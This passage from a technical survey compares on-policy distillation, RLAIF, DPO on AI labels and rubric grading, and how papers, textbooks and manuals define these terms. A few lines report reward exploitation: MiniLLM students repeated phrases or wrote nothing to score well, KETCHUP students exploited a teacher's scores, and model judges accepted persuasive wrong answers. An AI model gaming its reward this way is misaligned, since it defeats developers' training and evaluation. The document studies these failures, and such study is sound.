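$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_T(y \mid x)\big] + H(\pi)$$

The first part is the average reward over the policy's own responses, where each response's reward is the logarithm of the probability the teacher gives it. The second, $H(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$, is the policy's entropy, which is larger when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. Reinforcement learning researchers often add an entropy bonus to keep a policy from settling on one action too early.

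Suppose only two responses are possible, A and B, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 70% and 30%. The rewards are then −0.36 for A and −1.20 for B.

| Student's probability of A | Average reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.78 | 0.69 | −0.09 |
| 70% | −0.61 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 100% | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

A student that maximised the reward alone would always produce A. The entropy bonus makes 70% the best choice, so the student matches the teacher, but only if the bonus has a weight of exactly one. At half that weight, the best student would produce A 84% of the time.

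The on-policy distillation objective is also a special case of RLHF, in which the teacher's implicit reward replaces the reward model. In DPO, this implicit reward is $\beta \log (\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, measured relative to a reference model. When it is used in the standard RLHF objective, the reference model cancels, leaving $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T)$.

### MiniLLM

*MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a training method for language models, but reversed the divergence for a different reason. A small student can't reproduce everything a large teacher might write, and a student trained to cover all of it also gives probability to text the teacher would never produce. Reversing the divergence lets the student concentrate on what the teacher is most likely to write. The version published in 2024 had "Knowledge Distillation" in its title, which was later changed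 to "On-Policy Distillation".

The gradient has the form that reinforcement learning algorithms such as REINFORCE use:

$$\nabla \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_T) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\sum_t (R_t - 1)\,\nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big], \qquad R_t = \sum_{t' \ge t} \log \frac{\pi_T(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}{\pi(y_{t'} \mid x, y_{<t'})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the text before it. The reward for each token is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for it divided by the student's. $R_t$ sums these rewards from position $t$ to the end of the response, so it also depends on the tokens that follow $y_t$. The −1 appears because the reward depends on the student's probabilities, and it has no effect on average.

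Because Gu and colleagues used a form of reinforcement learning, they also faced its problems. Small students learned to repeat phrases because the teacher gives repetitive text a high probability, and therefore a high score. The sum in $R_t$ also favoured short responses, and some students wrote nothing. Gu and colleagues reduced the repetition by mixing the teacher's probabilities into the student's while it wrote, at a weight of 20%. They countered the preference for short responses by dividing the sum by the number of tokens. To reduce noise, they calculated the expected reward for the next token over the whole vocabulary instead of relying on the token the student had sampled.

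The table gives scores from GPT-4 on 500 test instructions, as a percentage of the score for the reference answers.

| Student and teacher | Fine-tuned on human answers | Fine-tuned on the teacher's text | MiniLLM | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 760 million and 1.5 billion parameters | 50.7 | 52.0 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| OPT, 6.7 and 13 billion | 67.9 | 69.6 | 70.8 | 70.3 |
| LLaMA, 7 and 13 billion | 73.0 | 73.6 | 76.4 | 79.0 |

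The OPT student slightly outscored its teacher. Gu and colleagues think this is because the teacher was trained only on other people's text, while the student was trained on its own and learned to continue after making mistakes.

### What the newer methods changed

Most developers now use a simpler version, which Lambert traces to a 2025 post from Thinking Machines Lab. Each token receives only its own log-ratio, the signal that Su and colleagues used to train a judge's critiques, and no credit for later tokens. The method is therefore closer to a tutor correcting each word of a student's draft than to reinforcement learning, whose central difficulty is delayed consequences. Lambert compares it to DAgger, an older robotics technique in which an expert labels the situations the learner reaches. DAgger's bound on accumulated error grows in proportion to the length of the task instead of its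 square, but Lambert offers DAgger only as an analogy for language models.

*Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (Peng, Lv and colleagues, 2026) measured a drawback of reversing the divergence. Suppose the teacher gives each of two tokens 50%, and the student gives one of them 0.1%. Because the student almost never writes that token, the push to raise its score is about 70 times weaker than under ordinary distillation. In the paper's tests, standard on-policy distillation increased the share of examined positions with serious gaps of this kind from 3.83% to 4.48%.

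They added the ordinary divergence at the 20% of positions where student and teacher disagreed most, and implemented the method as a policy gradient with a "distillation reward". The serious gaps fell to 2.79%. A 1.7-billion-parameter student averaged 33.4% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 31.6% for the standard method and 9.1% before training. With a 4-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher, the gain was only 0.6 points. That student reached 44.6% with standard on-policy distillation, close to the 44.0% the same base model reached through reinforcement learning on its own.

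*KETCHUP* (Fan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the reward from the teacher's raw scores, treating a token's score as an estimate of all the reward still to come. The reward for one token is its score minus the best score available at the next position. When these rewards are added over a block of several tokens, the scores in between cancel if the student chooses the teacher's highest-scoring tokens, which leaves fewer scores to add noise. Blocks of two to eight tokens worked best. A higher reward did not always bring better translations or summaries, so a student can exploit a teacher's scores much as a policy exploits a reward model.

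Other researchers have removed the stronger teacher here too. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the teacher is the same model with extra information in its prompt, such as a worked solution. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, presented at ICML 2026, adds error messages or a judge's written evaluation of a failed attempt. The model's probabilities with this feedback in the prompt are then used to train the model without it. According to Lambert, Cursor trained its coding model Composer 2.5 in a similar way. A judge checked the model's work for common bugs and inserted a hint where it found one, and the model learned to respond without the hint as it did with it. This is both learning from AI feedback and distillation, because the judge supplies the comment and the model's own probabilities supply the training signal.

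Yu, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Based Self-Distillation*, cite other researchers' findings that copying such a teacher can become unstable and make reasoning overconfident, with less hesitation and self-checking. They put a reward and a teacher into one objective, whose best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_T(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is the RLHF solution with the teacher in place of the reference model. If every response gets the same reward, it reduces to distillation. Suppose the teacher gives A 70% and B 30%, the reward for B is 1 point higher, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The best policy then gives B 76%, more than the teacher does, because B has the higher reward. In practice, Yu and colleagues never measure the reward. They train the student with a DPO-style loss that always treats the teacher's response as better than the student's.

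### Distilling with one word

Shen, Tu and Wang (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-based Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge*, use "distillation" for a method with no teacher text and no matching of probabilities. A small student writes a Python program to solve a school mathematics problem. An 8-billion-parameter judge, Qwen3-8B, reads it and answers whether it is correct, "Yes" or "No". The reward comes from the probabilities of those two tokens:

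$$r = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}, \quad \text{or } 0 \text{ if this is below } 0.35$$

If the judge assigns a probability of 0.6 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No", the reward is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.3), or about 0.67. The student then trains by PPO with a KL penalty. This is direct RLAIF with a different question for the judge.

Combining the method with rewards for verified answers improved student models with 125 and 350 million parameters by 5 to 10 points over verified rewards alone, and a 6.7-billion-parameter student by about 1.5 points. Part of the gain may come from training on more questions, because the judge could score hundreds of thousands that had no answer key.

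Shen and colleagues also compared this verdict with the reward used in on-policy distillation, which is the average log-probability per token that a large model gives a response. For 200 questions, they gave each large model one correct and one incorrect solution by the student, and counted how often the correct one scored higher.

| Large model | School maths (GSM8K): verdict | School maths: log-probability | Word problems (SVAMP): verdict | Word problems: log-probability |
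|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 88.0% | 81.5% | 93.0% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.0% | 81.0% | 87.5% | 79.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 49.5% | 87.0% | 64.0% |

Gemma's log-probabilities were no better than chance on the first set, although its verdicts were right 85% of the time. A large model may assign a high probability to a wrong solution and still recognise that it is wrong. Log-probabilities have the advantage of giving the student a signal for every token, while a verdict gives one number for the whole program.

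## How do writers use the terms differently?

Shen and colleagues could call their method distillation because the term has no fixed definition, and neither does "RLAIF". Some papers use "RLAIF" for methods that involve no reinforcement learning, and some definitions let a set of rules provide the judgements. To find out what a team did, a reader has to check the training method and the source of the judgements.

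### The same labels under different names

Two teams trained models on the same AI labels in the same month and gave the training different names. For *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four responses to each of 63,967 prompts, drawing at random from 17 models that ranged from Alpaca 7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 scored each response from 1 to 5 for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, using a written description of what each score meant. The team had it score the four responses together so that it would apply the same standard to each.

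They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model, UltraRM, and first used it for *best-of-n sampling*, in which a trained model writes several responses and the reward model picks one, so the policy isn't trained further. Picking the best of 16 responses raised UltraLM-13B's win rate on AlpacaEval from 77% to 92%. They also trained UltraLM-13B by PPO against UltraRM, which raised its average win rate on three chat benchmarks from 53% to 70%. They call the PPO training "RLAIF", and it follows the canonical form.

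GPT-4 was both the source of the labels and the grader, so the team had three people check a sample of 266 comparisons. The policy won 64% on average by their majority votes and 67% by GPT-4's judgments. The gap was larger on one benchmark, UltraChat, where the policy won 61% of the time according to GPT-4 and 46% according to the annotators.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, used the same GPT-4 scores without reinforcement learning. They first fine-tuned Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they then paired the response that had the highest average score with one of the other three, picked at random, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the first. Zephyr-7B scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a chat test graded by GPT-4. Llama 2-Chat 70B, which was trained on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86.

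Tunstall and colleagues, who trained Zephyr, call the preference labels "AI Feedback (AIF)" and the training "distilled direct preference optimization". They distinguish DPO from earlier work on AI feedback, which had "primarily focused on using RL methods" such as PPO. Yet four months later Sharma and colleagues listed Zephyr among the successes of RLAIF. They justify using DPO for RLAIF by saying it is simpler while "optimizing the same objective". The objective is the same, but DPO on a fixed dataset never samples from the policy or rewards the policy's own outputs.

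Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF-V*, put the term in the name of their method, which also trains with DPO. They wanted to stop models that describe images from mentioning things that aren't there. Each round works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question about an image several times. The settings stay the same, so the answers differ in content more than in style.
2. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and the team turns each claim into a yes-or-no question.
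3. A judge that can read images answers each question. The answer's score is minus the number of claims for which "no" was more probable than "yes".
4. The model trains with DPO on pairs of answers with different scores, and the result starts the next round.

People agreed with 96.7% of the pairs built by splitting the answers, compared with 66.7% when the judge scored whole answers. With a 34-billion-parameter judge, the share of a 7-billion-parameter model's image descriptions that mentioned absent objects fell from 54.5% to 10.5%, slightly below the judge's own 12.6%. When a 12-billion-parameter model judged itself, its share fell from 19.4% to 4.5%.

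Yu and colleagues took the idea of training in rounds from *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, which Guo, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. In that method, the current policy writes two responses at every training step, a language model picks the better one, and the policy trains on that choice immediately with a DPO-style loss. As in direct RLAIF, the method uses no separate reward model. Thomas Mesnard worked on both this paper and Lee and colleagues' *RLAIF*, but the later team named its method "online AI feedback".

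| Work | Training method | Responses the policy learns from | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | PPO against a reward model | Its own, throughout training | RLAIF |
| Tunstall and colleagues | DPO | Other models', collected beforehand | Distilled DPO |
| Sharma and colleagues | DPO | A teacher's and its own, collected beforehand | RLAIF |
| Yu and colleagues | DPO in rounds | Its own, collected afresh each round | RLAIF-V |
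| Guo and colleagues | DPO and similar losses | Its own, at every step | Online AI feedback |

The name doesn't reflect the method. Online AI feedback is closer to reinforcement learning than any method Sharma and colleagues ran, because the policy keeps receiving feedback on its latest outputs.

### What may act as the judge

Most definitions require some kind of AI system. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) refer to "evaluations from other AI systems" in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*. Taken literally, "other" excludes models that judge themselves, such as the 12-billion-parameter model in RLAIF-V and the self-rewarding models that Yuan and colleagues trained at Meta.

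Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, draw the line much further out. RLAIF, in their account, takes its rewards from "pre-trained models or rule-based systems". Their own system, CoRAL, trains a model to write the comments that programmers leave on each other's code, and they tested two rewards:

- One measures how close a generated comment comes in meaning to the comment a human reviewer wrote. In their example the reviewer asked, "can you move the declaration outside of the loop?" A comment advising the programmer to initialise the variable before the "for" block should earn a high reward, although it shares few words with the original.
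- The other gives the comment to a second model, which edits the code accordingly. A formula then compares the edit with the one the programmers really made.

Neither reward contains a judgement of quality in Bai and colleagues' sense. The second model makes the change described in the comment but does not rate the comment, and both rewards depend on what people wrote. Ben Sghaier and colleagues say only that RLHF inspired their approach, but their definition of RLAIF is broad enough to include it.

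If rules count as AI feedback, the BLEU rewards of 2015 were also RLAIF. The wide definition also overlaps with *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is right. Ben Sghaier and colleagues classify a compiler that accepts or rejects a model's code as a rule-based system, while Srivastava and Aggarwal classify it as an external verifier.

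Yu and colleagues distinguish rules from models as sources of feedback, at least in their results, where the main table has separate entries for people, particular models and "Rule". "Rule" covers methods whose developers distort an image or edit a response, so they know in advance which version is worse and need no judge.

Their introduction is less careful. It cites three works as existing RLAIF methods that draw feedback from proprietary models, but the results table lists one of them, HA-DPO, under "Rule". Another changes how a model picks its words while answering, and the paper's supplement lists it among the methods that use no feedback.

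### Human labels inside AI feedback

Writers differ on whether RLAIF still uses human feedback. Ben Sghaier and colleagues write that AI feedback "replaces" human feedback, while Srivastava and Aggarwal write that it "replaces or augments" human feedback. The survey *Large Language Models Post-training* (Tie, 2025) describes RLAIF as a method that "combines human feedback with AI-generated feedback".

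The founding experiment fits the looser definitions, because people provided the helpfulness labels and a model provided the harmlessness labels. In later work, the mixture of human and AI labels can be easy to miss.

Cui and colleagues, for example, present UltraFeedback as an AI feedback dataset, and GPT-4 produced every score in it. But they also trained the reward model for their RLAIF run on three outside datasets: Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, OpenAI's comparisons of summaries, and a collection of Reddit users' votes.

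The team also trained a reward model on GPT-4's scores alone, so readers can see the effect of the outside labels. The table shows how often each version correctly predicted human choices.

| Test set | GPT-4's scores alone | With the outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpfulness | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| OpenAI summaries | 66.8% | 74.0% |
| Reddit votes | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| WebGPT (questions answered by web search) | 65.1% | 65.2% |

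The outside labels helped on the three test sets that match them but made no difference on WebGPT, which neither version of the reward model had trained on. The reward model seems to have learned from them the preferences of particular groups of people, and little that carried over to new material. The policy was still trained against the mixed version, so its 17-point gain is a result for feedback that came mostly or partly from AI. The published figures don't show how well a policy trained on GPT-4's scores alone would have done.

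### Are written principles required?

Some writers include Anthropic's constitution in the definition of RLAIF, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* does. Others treat Constitutional AI as one variety of RLAIF but describe only its supervised phase, which involves no reinforcement learning.

Srivastava and Aggarwal's survey describes Constitutional AI as "a specialized form of RLAIF" in which models "critique and revise their own outputs" by fixed principles. Critique and revision belong to the supervised stage of Anthropic's method, so this description leaves out the rewards that reinforcement learning uses.

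Cui and colleagues summarise Constitutional AI as letting models refine their responses "given a set of regulations". Tie covers it under self-refinement in a chapter on reasoning.

RLAIF without a constitution is common in practice. Yu and colleagues' judge answers factual questions about a picture, so it needs no standard of conduct. Cui and colleagues' method is an intermediate case, because they gave GPT-4 detailed scoring instructions but no list of values. They did write principles, but they put them in the instructions to the 17 models that wrote the responses, to make the responses more varied.

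Any language model used as a judge needs some instruction, even if it is only "Which summary is better?" If every instruction counts as a principle, requiring principles excludes nothing. Requiring a list of values would exclude most of what researchers have published as RLAIF, including the summarisation experiments by Lee and colleagues.

### Who gets the credit

Writers who name an origin usually name Bai and colleagues, but their references don't always lead to the right paper. Yuntao Bai was the first author of two Anthropic papers in 2022. The April paper described training an assistant on crowdworkers' comparisons, and the December paper was *Constitutional AI*.

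Sharma and colleagues credit RLAIF to "Bai et al. (2022)", but the only matching entry in their reference list is the April paper, which reports an experiment with human feedback. They almost certainly meant the December paper, because they describe a model generating preferences for a reward model, which is what that paper reports. Cui and colleagues cite both papers, as 2022a and 2022b, and cite the correct one for AI feedback.

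Tie states that a numbered reference "proposed" RLAIF. The survey's table of self-refinement methods lists that number with the name "CAI Revisions", a 52-billion-parameter model and the date December 2022. Those details match *Constitutional AI*, so the credit is right. However, the table wrongly marks the method as involving no fine-tuning. Anthropic fine-tuned a model on the revisions.

The names RLAIF and Constitutional AI both come from *Constitutional AI*, and later researchers dropped the constitution. Srivastava and Aggarwal cite a different work for each and call Constitutional AI a specialised form of RLAIF, so a reader could easily conclude that Anthropic narrowed an existing general method.

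RLAIF-V does not cite Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, the founding paper on RLAIF. When Yu and colleagues introduce RLAIF, they cite only Lee and colleagues, who credit Anthropic. A reader who relied on RLAIF-V would date RLAIF to September 2023, nine months too late.

### Where rubric grading belongs

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer, often written for one question. For a question about a minor burn, one criterion might be that the answer advises cool running water.

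Rubrics have features of both AI feedback and verifiable rewards, and writers have classified them both ways. A language model does the grading, as in RLAIF, but it answers a series of narrow questions with fairly definite answers, which looks more like checking a response than stating a preference.

In 2025, Gunjal and colleagues presented *Rubrics as Rewards* as a way to extend verifiable rewards to subjects such as medicine, where no program can check the answer. Srivastava and Aggarwal's definition would exclude it, because they limit verifiable rewards to tasks in which "correctness can be programmatically checked".

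In his 2026 textbook, Lambert treats rubrics as AI feedback written for a specific prompt. Anthropic seems to take a similar view in its complaint about DeepSeek, where it describes rubric grading as the work of a reward model. Xie and colleagues, who use a small probe for rubric grading, call the grader a judge in their title.

The case for calling a method AI feedback is stronger when a model does the grading, because the method then has the weaknesses of a model judge. A language model can accept a persuasive wrong answer, as the judges in Zhou's 2026 experiments did, whereas persuasive comments in code don't help it pass a unit test. A rubric can combine both kinds of grading, since a program can check "under 200 words" but "explains the risk clearly" needs a judge.

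Grading answers in parts predates the current interest in rubrics. In 2023, UltraFeedback had GPT-4 apply what amounts to a general rubric to every prompt, with four scores that each had a written scale. RLAIF-V instead takes its checklist from the claims in the answer, so it can catch false statements but not important omissions.

### Five abbreviations that begin with "d"

The letter "d" stands for "distilled" in some abbreviations and "direct" in others.

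| Abbreviation | Full name | Used by | What the policy learns from | Reward model | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSFT | Distilled supervised fine-tuning | Tunstall and colleagues | A teacher's answers | No | No |
| dDPO | Distilled direct preference optimisation | Tunstall and colleagues | A teacher's verdicts on pairs | No | No |
| dPPO | Distilled PPO | Tunstall and colleagues | Scores from a reward model fitted to a teacher's preferences | Yes | Yes |
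| d-DPO | Distilled DPO | Fisch and colleagues | The gaps between a reward model's scores | Yes | No |
| d-RLAIF | Direct RLAIF | Lee and colleagues | A judge's scores for the policy's own responses | No | Yes |

For Tunstall and colleagues, "distilled" means that a stronger model supplied the data, whatever the algorithm. Their dPPO is therefore the same as canonical RLAIF, and they apply the term to Xwin-LM, a family of open models from the same period. Their dDPO differs from ordinary DPO only in that the stronger model labels the data.

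d-DPO and dDPO use different losses, though their names differ only by a hyphen. Suppose GPT-4 gives three responses average scores of 4.25, 4 and 1.5. Tunstall and colleagues' dDPO marks the first as the winner and picks one of the others as the loser. The label is the same whichever it picks, and the DPO loss keeps falling as the model being trained favors the winner more strongly.

If a developer used the same scores as rewards in the loss of Fisch and colleagues, with $\beta$ at 0.5, the best policy would multiply the odds of the first response over the second by $e^{0.25/0.5}$, or about 1.6, and over the third by $e^{2.75/0.5}$, or about 245. A reader who saw "distilled DPO" in a results table and assumed the wrong paper would be wrong about whether there was a reward model and whether the size of the score gaps mattered.

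Writers also disagree about whether distillation is a good thing. Tunstall and colleagues aim to align a small model "entirely through distillation". Yu and colleagues use the word as a criticism. They object that earlier methods only transfer the abilities of proprietary models, which they call a "temporary solution", and propose feedback from a model of equal strength instead.

### A result that depends on what "RL" means

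This loose usage matters most in the paper by Sharma and colleagues. Its abstract questions "the complexity of this RL step" and concludes that the step's gains are "virtually entirely due to" using a weaker model to write the demonstrations than to give the feedback. A reader who knows RLAIF from Bai or Lee would take this to mean that reinforcement learning against an AI judge adds almost nothing beyond copying a strong model's answers.

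However, the "RL step" in the experiments was DPO on a fixed set of pairs, so it lacked most of the complexity questioned in the abstract.

The difference matters for one of the paper's explanations, that the student explored too little to find good responses. That problem should be worst with a fixed dataset. In canonical or direct RLAIF, the policy writes new responses after every update, and as it improves it can reach responses it would hardly ever have produced at the start. The paper allows that AI feedback may work well if the data contain enough exploration and the labels are good.

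Cui and colleagues used PPO, but their result can't settle the matter. UltraLM had been trained on GPT-3.5's conversations, while GPT-4 supplied the new labels. This is the mismatch that Sharma and colleagues warn about. Cui and colleagues also did not compare the policy with one that had imitated GPT-4.

The term "RLAIF" is also ambiguous. Bai and colleagues use it only for the reinforcement learning stage. Sharma and colleagues use it for a pipeline that starts with fine-tuning on a teacher's answers, so their main comparison with imitation doesn't isolate the effect of the AI feedback. Only their test in which GPT-4 both wrote the demonstrations and gave the feedback isolates that effect.

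Their result is therefore narrower than the abstract suggests, because it covers only DPO on a fixed set of verdicts. It doesn't show how well reinforcement learning against an AI judge would have done.

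## Which sources define the terms best?

A writer can avoid this kind of ambiguity by citing a definition and keeping to it. Textbooks, reviews, standards and software manuals are the obvious places to look, but they differ on what counts as RLAIF, and few cover reward distillation.

### Two textbooks

Lambert's textbook, in the edition of 11 September 2026, gives the broadest definitions. It describes AI feedback as a "larger set of techniques" in which a model produces "data explaining the quality of a certain input". Developers can use that data to train a model by any method, or only to evaluate one. RLAIF is the subset in which a model replaces people in the RLHF pipeline.

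Having two terms helps with cases like Zephyr, because a writer can say that Tunstall and colleagues trained it on AI feedback without first deciding whether DPO is reinforcement learning.

The broad term, however, covers too much if taken literally. A reward model trained on people's comparisons also produces data about the quality of a response, so ordinary RLHF would count as using AI feedback. On-policy distillation might count too, since Lambert describes the teacher's signal as "per-token feedback from another LLM", although he discusses the method separately.

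The book is also a weak source for what Anthropic did in 2022. In Lambert's account the judge compares replies "from a previous RLHF dataset", whereas Anthropic's fine-tuned model generated new ones. The book is more helpful on how Constitutional AI relates to AI feedback, which confused people at first. Lambert suggests treating Constitutional AI as the example that started the wider field of RLAIF. The book's glossary has no entry for RLAIF, so a citation has to point to the chapter. It should also give the date of the edition, because Lambert says later versions may reorganise the material on distillation.

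Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers the whole field and gives RLAIF two paragraphs, under the heading "Learning the reward model from AI feedback (RLAIF)". It first describes asking a language model which response is better and fitting a reward model to its answers, then the alternative of asking the language model for the reward directly. The next sentence begins "This is called RLAIF", and "this" could mean the second method or both. The heading suggests a third reading, that only the method with a reward model counts as RLAIF.

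Murphy's citations make the third reading unlikely. The passage lists five works as examples of RLAIF with models that can read images, and a later section cites the same five for using such a model "to define a reward function". Murphy also uses the phrase "AI feedback" for Motif, in which Llama 2 compared pairs of game messages, but refers the reader to the section on human feedback for an explanation. The most natural reading is that RLAIF covers both methods, but a writer who cites Murphy for this has to supply that interpretation, which is a good reason to cite another source.

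### A definition by formula

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) wrote a review of RLHF for statisticians, subtitled *A Statistical Perspective*. Their definition is the most exact. In RLHF, the training data reflect the probability that a person prefers one response to another. RLAIF replaces that probability with a model's:

$$P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) \;\longrightarrow\; P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$$

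The formula shows how a judge's bias affects the policy. Suppose people prefer A to B 70% of the time, but the judge estimates 90%. A reward model fitted to the judge's probabilities will score A 2.20 above B, while one fitted to people's preferences would score it 0.85 above. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the best policy then multiplies the odds of A over B by 81 instead of 5.4.

Their prose covers more than the formula. They write that the judge may produce "pairwise preferences or scalar scores", and that developers can use the labels to "train a reward model or directly optimize the policy". The first phrase covers judges that score one response at a time, where there is no comparison probability to replace. The second covers DPO, which Liu, Shi and Sun treat as a one-stage version of RLHF.

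The formula also assumes that there is one human probability to replace. Elsewhere in the review, the same researchers explain that annotators differ in their values and reliability, and ask whether a reward model should match the average person, a subgroup or an individual. If half of a population prefers A 90% of the time and the other half 30%, the average is 60%, so a judge that answers 60% matches the average but neither group.

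"Replaces" is also a little too strong. Liu, Shi and Sun note that many systems keep some human supervision to maintain quality, as Anthropic's did in 2022.

### Standards and manuals

Official sources are less up to date than the textbooks. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish a joint standard for AI vocabulary, and its draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC (2025), went to a vote in late 2025. The draft includes new definitions of "token", "prompt", "foundation model" and "large language model", but not of RLHF, RLAIF, reward models or distillation. It describes AI alignment as the effort to keep the use and outcomes of AI systems in line with human values, without tying it to a training method. The European edition of the amendment has a publication date of March 2027.

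Glossaries for policymakers can define RLHF, verifiable rewards and distillation and still have no entry for RLAIF.

Software manuals have to be more practical, because customers must choose between options. AWS's *RFT* (for "reinforcement fine-tuning") is a page in the manual for SageMaker AI, a service for training models from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). It describes two kinds of training. With verifiable rewards, a program checks each response. RLAIF "uses another LLM as a judge" to evaluate the policy's responses during training, following a prompt in ordinary language. The page doesn't mention a separate stage for training a reward model, so AWS's RLAIF is direct RLAIF. One of the ready-made prompts is for grading against a rubric.

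The options for RLAIF and verifiable rewards share almost all their settings, but the customer chooses a prompt for the judge in RLAIF and a checking program for verifiable rewards. This is a good practical argument for defining RLAIF by where the reward comes from.

The manual uses "reward model" less precisely. Its data format for both options calls the field that sets up the scoring `reward_model`. The example for verifiable rewards, a school maths problem, has no reward model in the usual sense. Its `reward_model` field holds the correct answer, 72, and specifies that a rule should do the checking.

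AWS uses the same division elsewhere. It assigned rule-based graders to objective tasks and AI judges to subjective ones when it announced reinforcement fine-tuning for Bedrock, its service for building applications on existing models. Another AWS announcement lists DPO, verifiable rewards and RLAIF as three separate techniques.

The division doesn't settle how to classify an objective task that a model judges. Liu, Shi and Sun list under RLAIF an example in which GPT-4o marks answers to medical questions as right or wrong, but the original paper describes these problems as "verifiable" in its title. The example is verifiable reward if classified by task and RLAIF if classified by grader.

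### Eight cases

The table applies each definition to the same eight cases. The last column shows whether each case counts as what Fisch and colleagues call reward model distillation, and the other columns show whether it counts as RLAIF. An entry of "AI feedback" means that Lambert's wider term clearly covers the case but "RLAIF" may not. The rubric grader scores the policy's responses during reinforcement learning. In the seventh case, the reward model was trained on human comparisons.

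| Case | Bai and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Lambert | Murphy | Liu, Shi and Sun | AWS | Fisch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional AI | Second stage | Second stage | Second stage | Probably | Both stages | Unclear | No |
| Canonical RLAIF | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Direct RLAIF | No | Yes | AI feedback | Probably | Prose yes, formula no | Yes | No |
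| DPO on AI labels | No | No | AI feedback | Unclear | Yes | No | No |
| Rubric grader | No | Yes | AI feedback | Probably | Prose yes, formula no | Yes | No |
| Unit-test reward | No | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Reward-model-to-policy distillation | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |
| On-policy distillation | No | No | Unclear | No | No | No | No |

The entries follow each definition's wording strictly, so a "no" doesn't mean the writers would object to the wider use. For example, Bai and colleagues described a reward model because their method used one.

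The six definitions of RLAIF are consistent on unit tests and differ most on whether DPO on AI labels counts. It is unclear whether Murphy's definition includes DPO, because the passage on RLAIF doesn't mention it but the book lists it among its reinforcement learning algorithms.

*Constitutional AI* and Amazon's SageMaker manual use "reinforcement learning from AI feedback" for different procedures, and no case clearly fits both definitions. In *Constitutional AI*, by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, the AI judge labels pairs of responses for a reward model, while Amazon's judge scores responses as they arrive.

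A rubric can also combine two rows of the table, with a program grading some criteria and a judge grading the rest. Only the judge's share of the reward comes from AI feedback.

### What to cite for each meaning

No single source serves for every meaning:

- For the origin of the name, and for the method with a reward model, cite Bai and colleagues. Their paper is also the right source for how Constitutional AI worked.
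- For the difference between canonical and direct RLAIF, cite Lee and colleagues in the version of September 2024, since the earlier versions use other names.
- For AI feedback as a family that includes DPO, rubrics and evaluation, cite Lambert, with the date of the edition.
- For an analysis of how a judge's bias affects training, cite Liu, Shi and Sun, and say whether the formula or the wider prose applies.
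- For the line between RLAIF and verifiable rewards, cite Liu, Shi and Sun again. They restrict verifiable rewards to checkers, program runs and external tools. The AWS manual is useful as evidence of how engineers use the terms, but it has no date, and a company can change such a page at any time.
- For reward model distillation, cite Fisch and colleagues.

Murphy's book is a good source on reinforcement learning in general but not on these terms. Its headings that contain "distillation" concern other topics, such as random network distillation.

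For distillation in its original sense, Lambert's chapter is better than Lambert's glossary. The glossary warns that the word is "overloaded". It separates the everyday meaning from *knowledge distillation*, which uses the teacher's probabilities. But its formula for knowledge distillation leaves out a sum. In the chapter, the loss at each position $t$ covers every token $k$ that could come next:

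$$L_t = -\sum_{k} q_t(k)\,\log p_t(k)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability and $p$ the student's. The glossary's version counts only the token $x_t$ that appears in the text, $-q_t(x_t)\log p_t(x_t)$. Suppose there are two possible tokens, the teacher gives them 70% and 30%, and the training text contains them in those proportions. With the chapter's formula, the student's best choice is also 70%. With the glossary's, taken literally, it is 84%, because the teacher's preference counts twice, once in the text and once in the weight.

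### A wording for RLAIF

The following definition keeps the eight cases apart:

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is reinforcement learning in which some or all of the reward comes from a model's judgements of quality, made by applying written instructions. The model may score the policy's responses itself (direct RLAIF) or label data that developers use to train a reward model (canonical RLAIF).

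"Some or all" allows for the human labels in Anthropic's experiment. "Judgements of quality" excludes on-policy distillation, where the teacher supplies token probabilities without judging whether the response is good. "Written instructions" includes rubrics but excludes single-purpose classifiers, such as the one Ziegler and colleagues trained on Amazon reviews. The medical example counts as RLAIF because GPT-4o does the grading.

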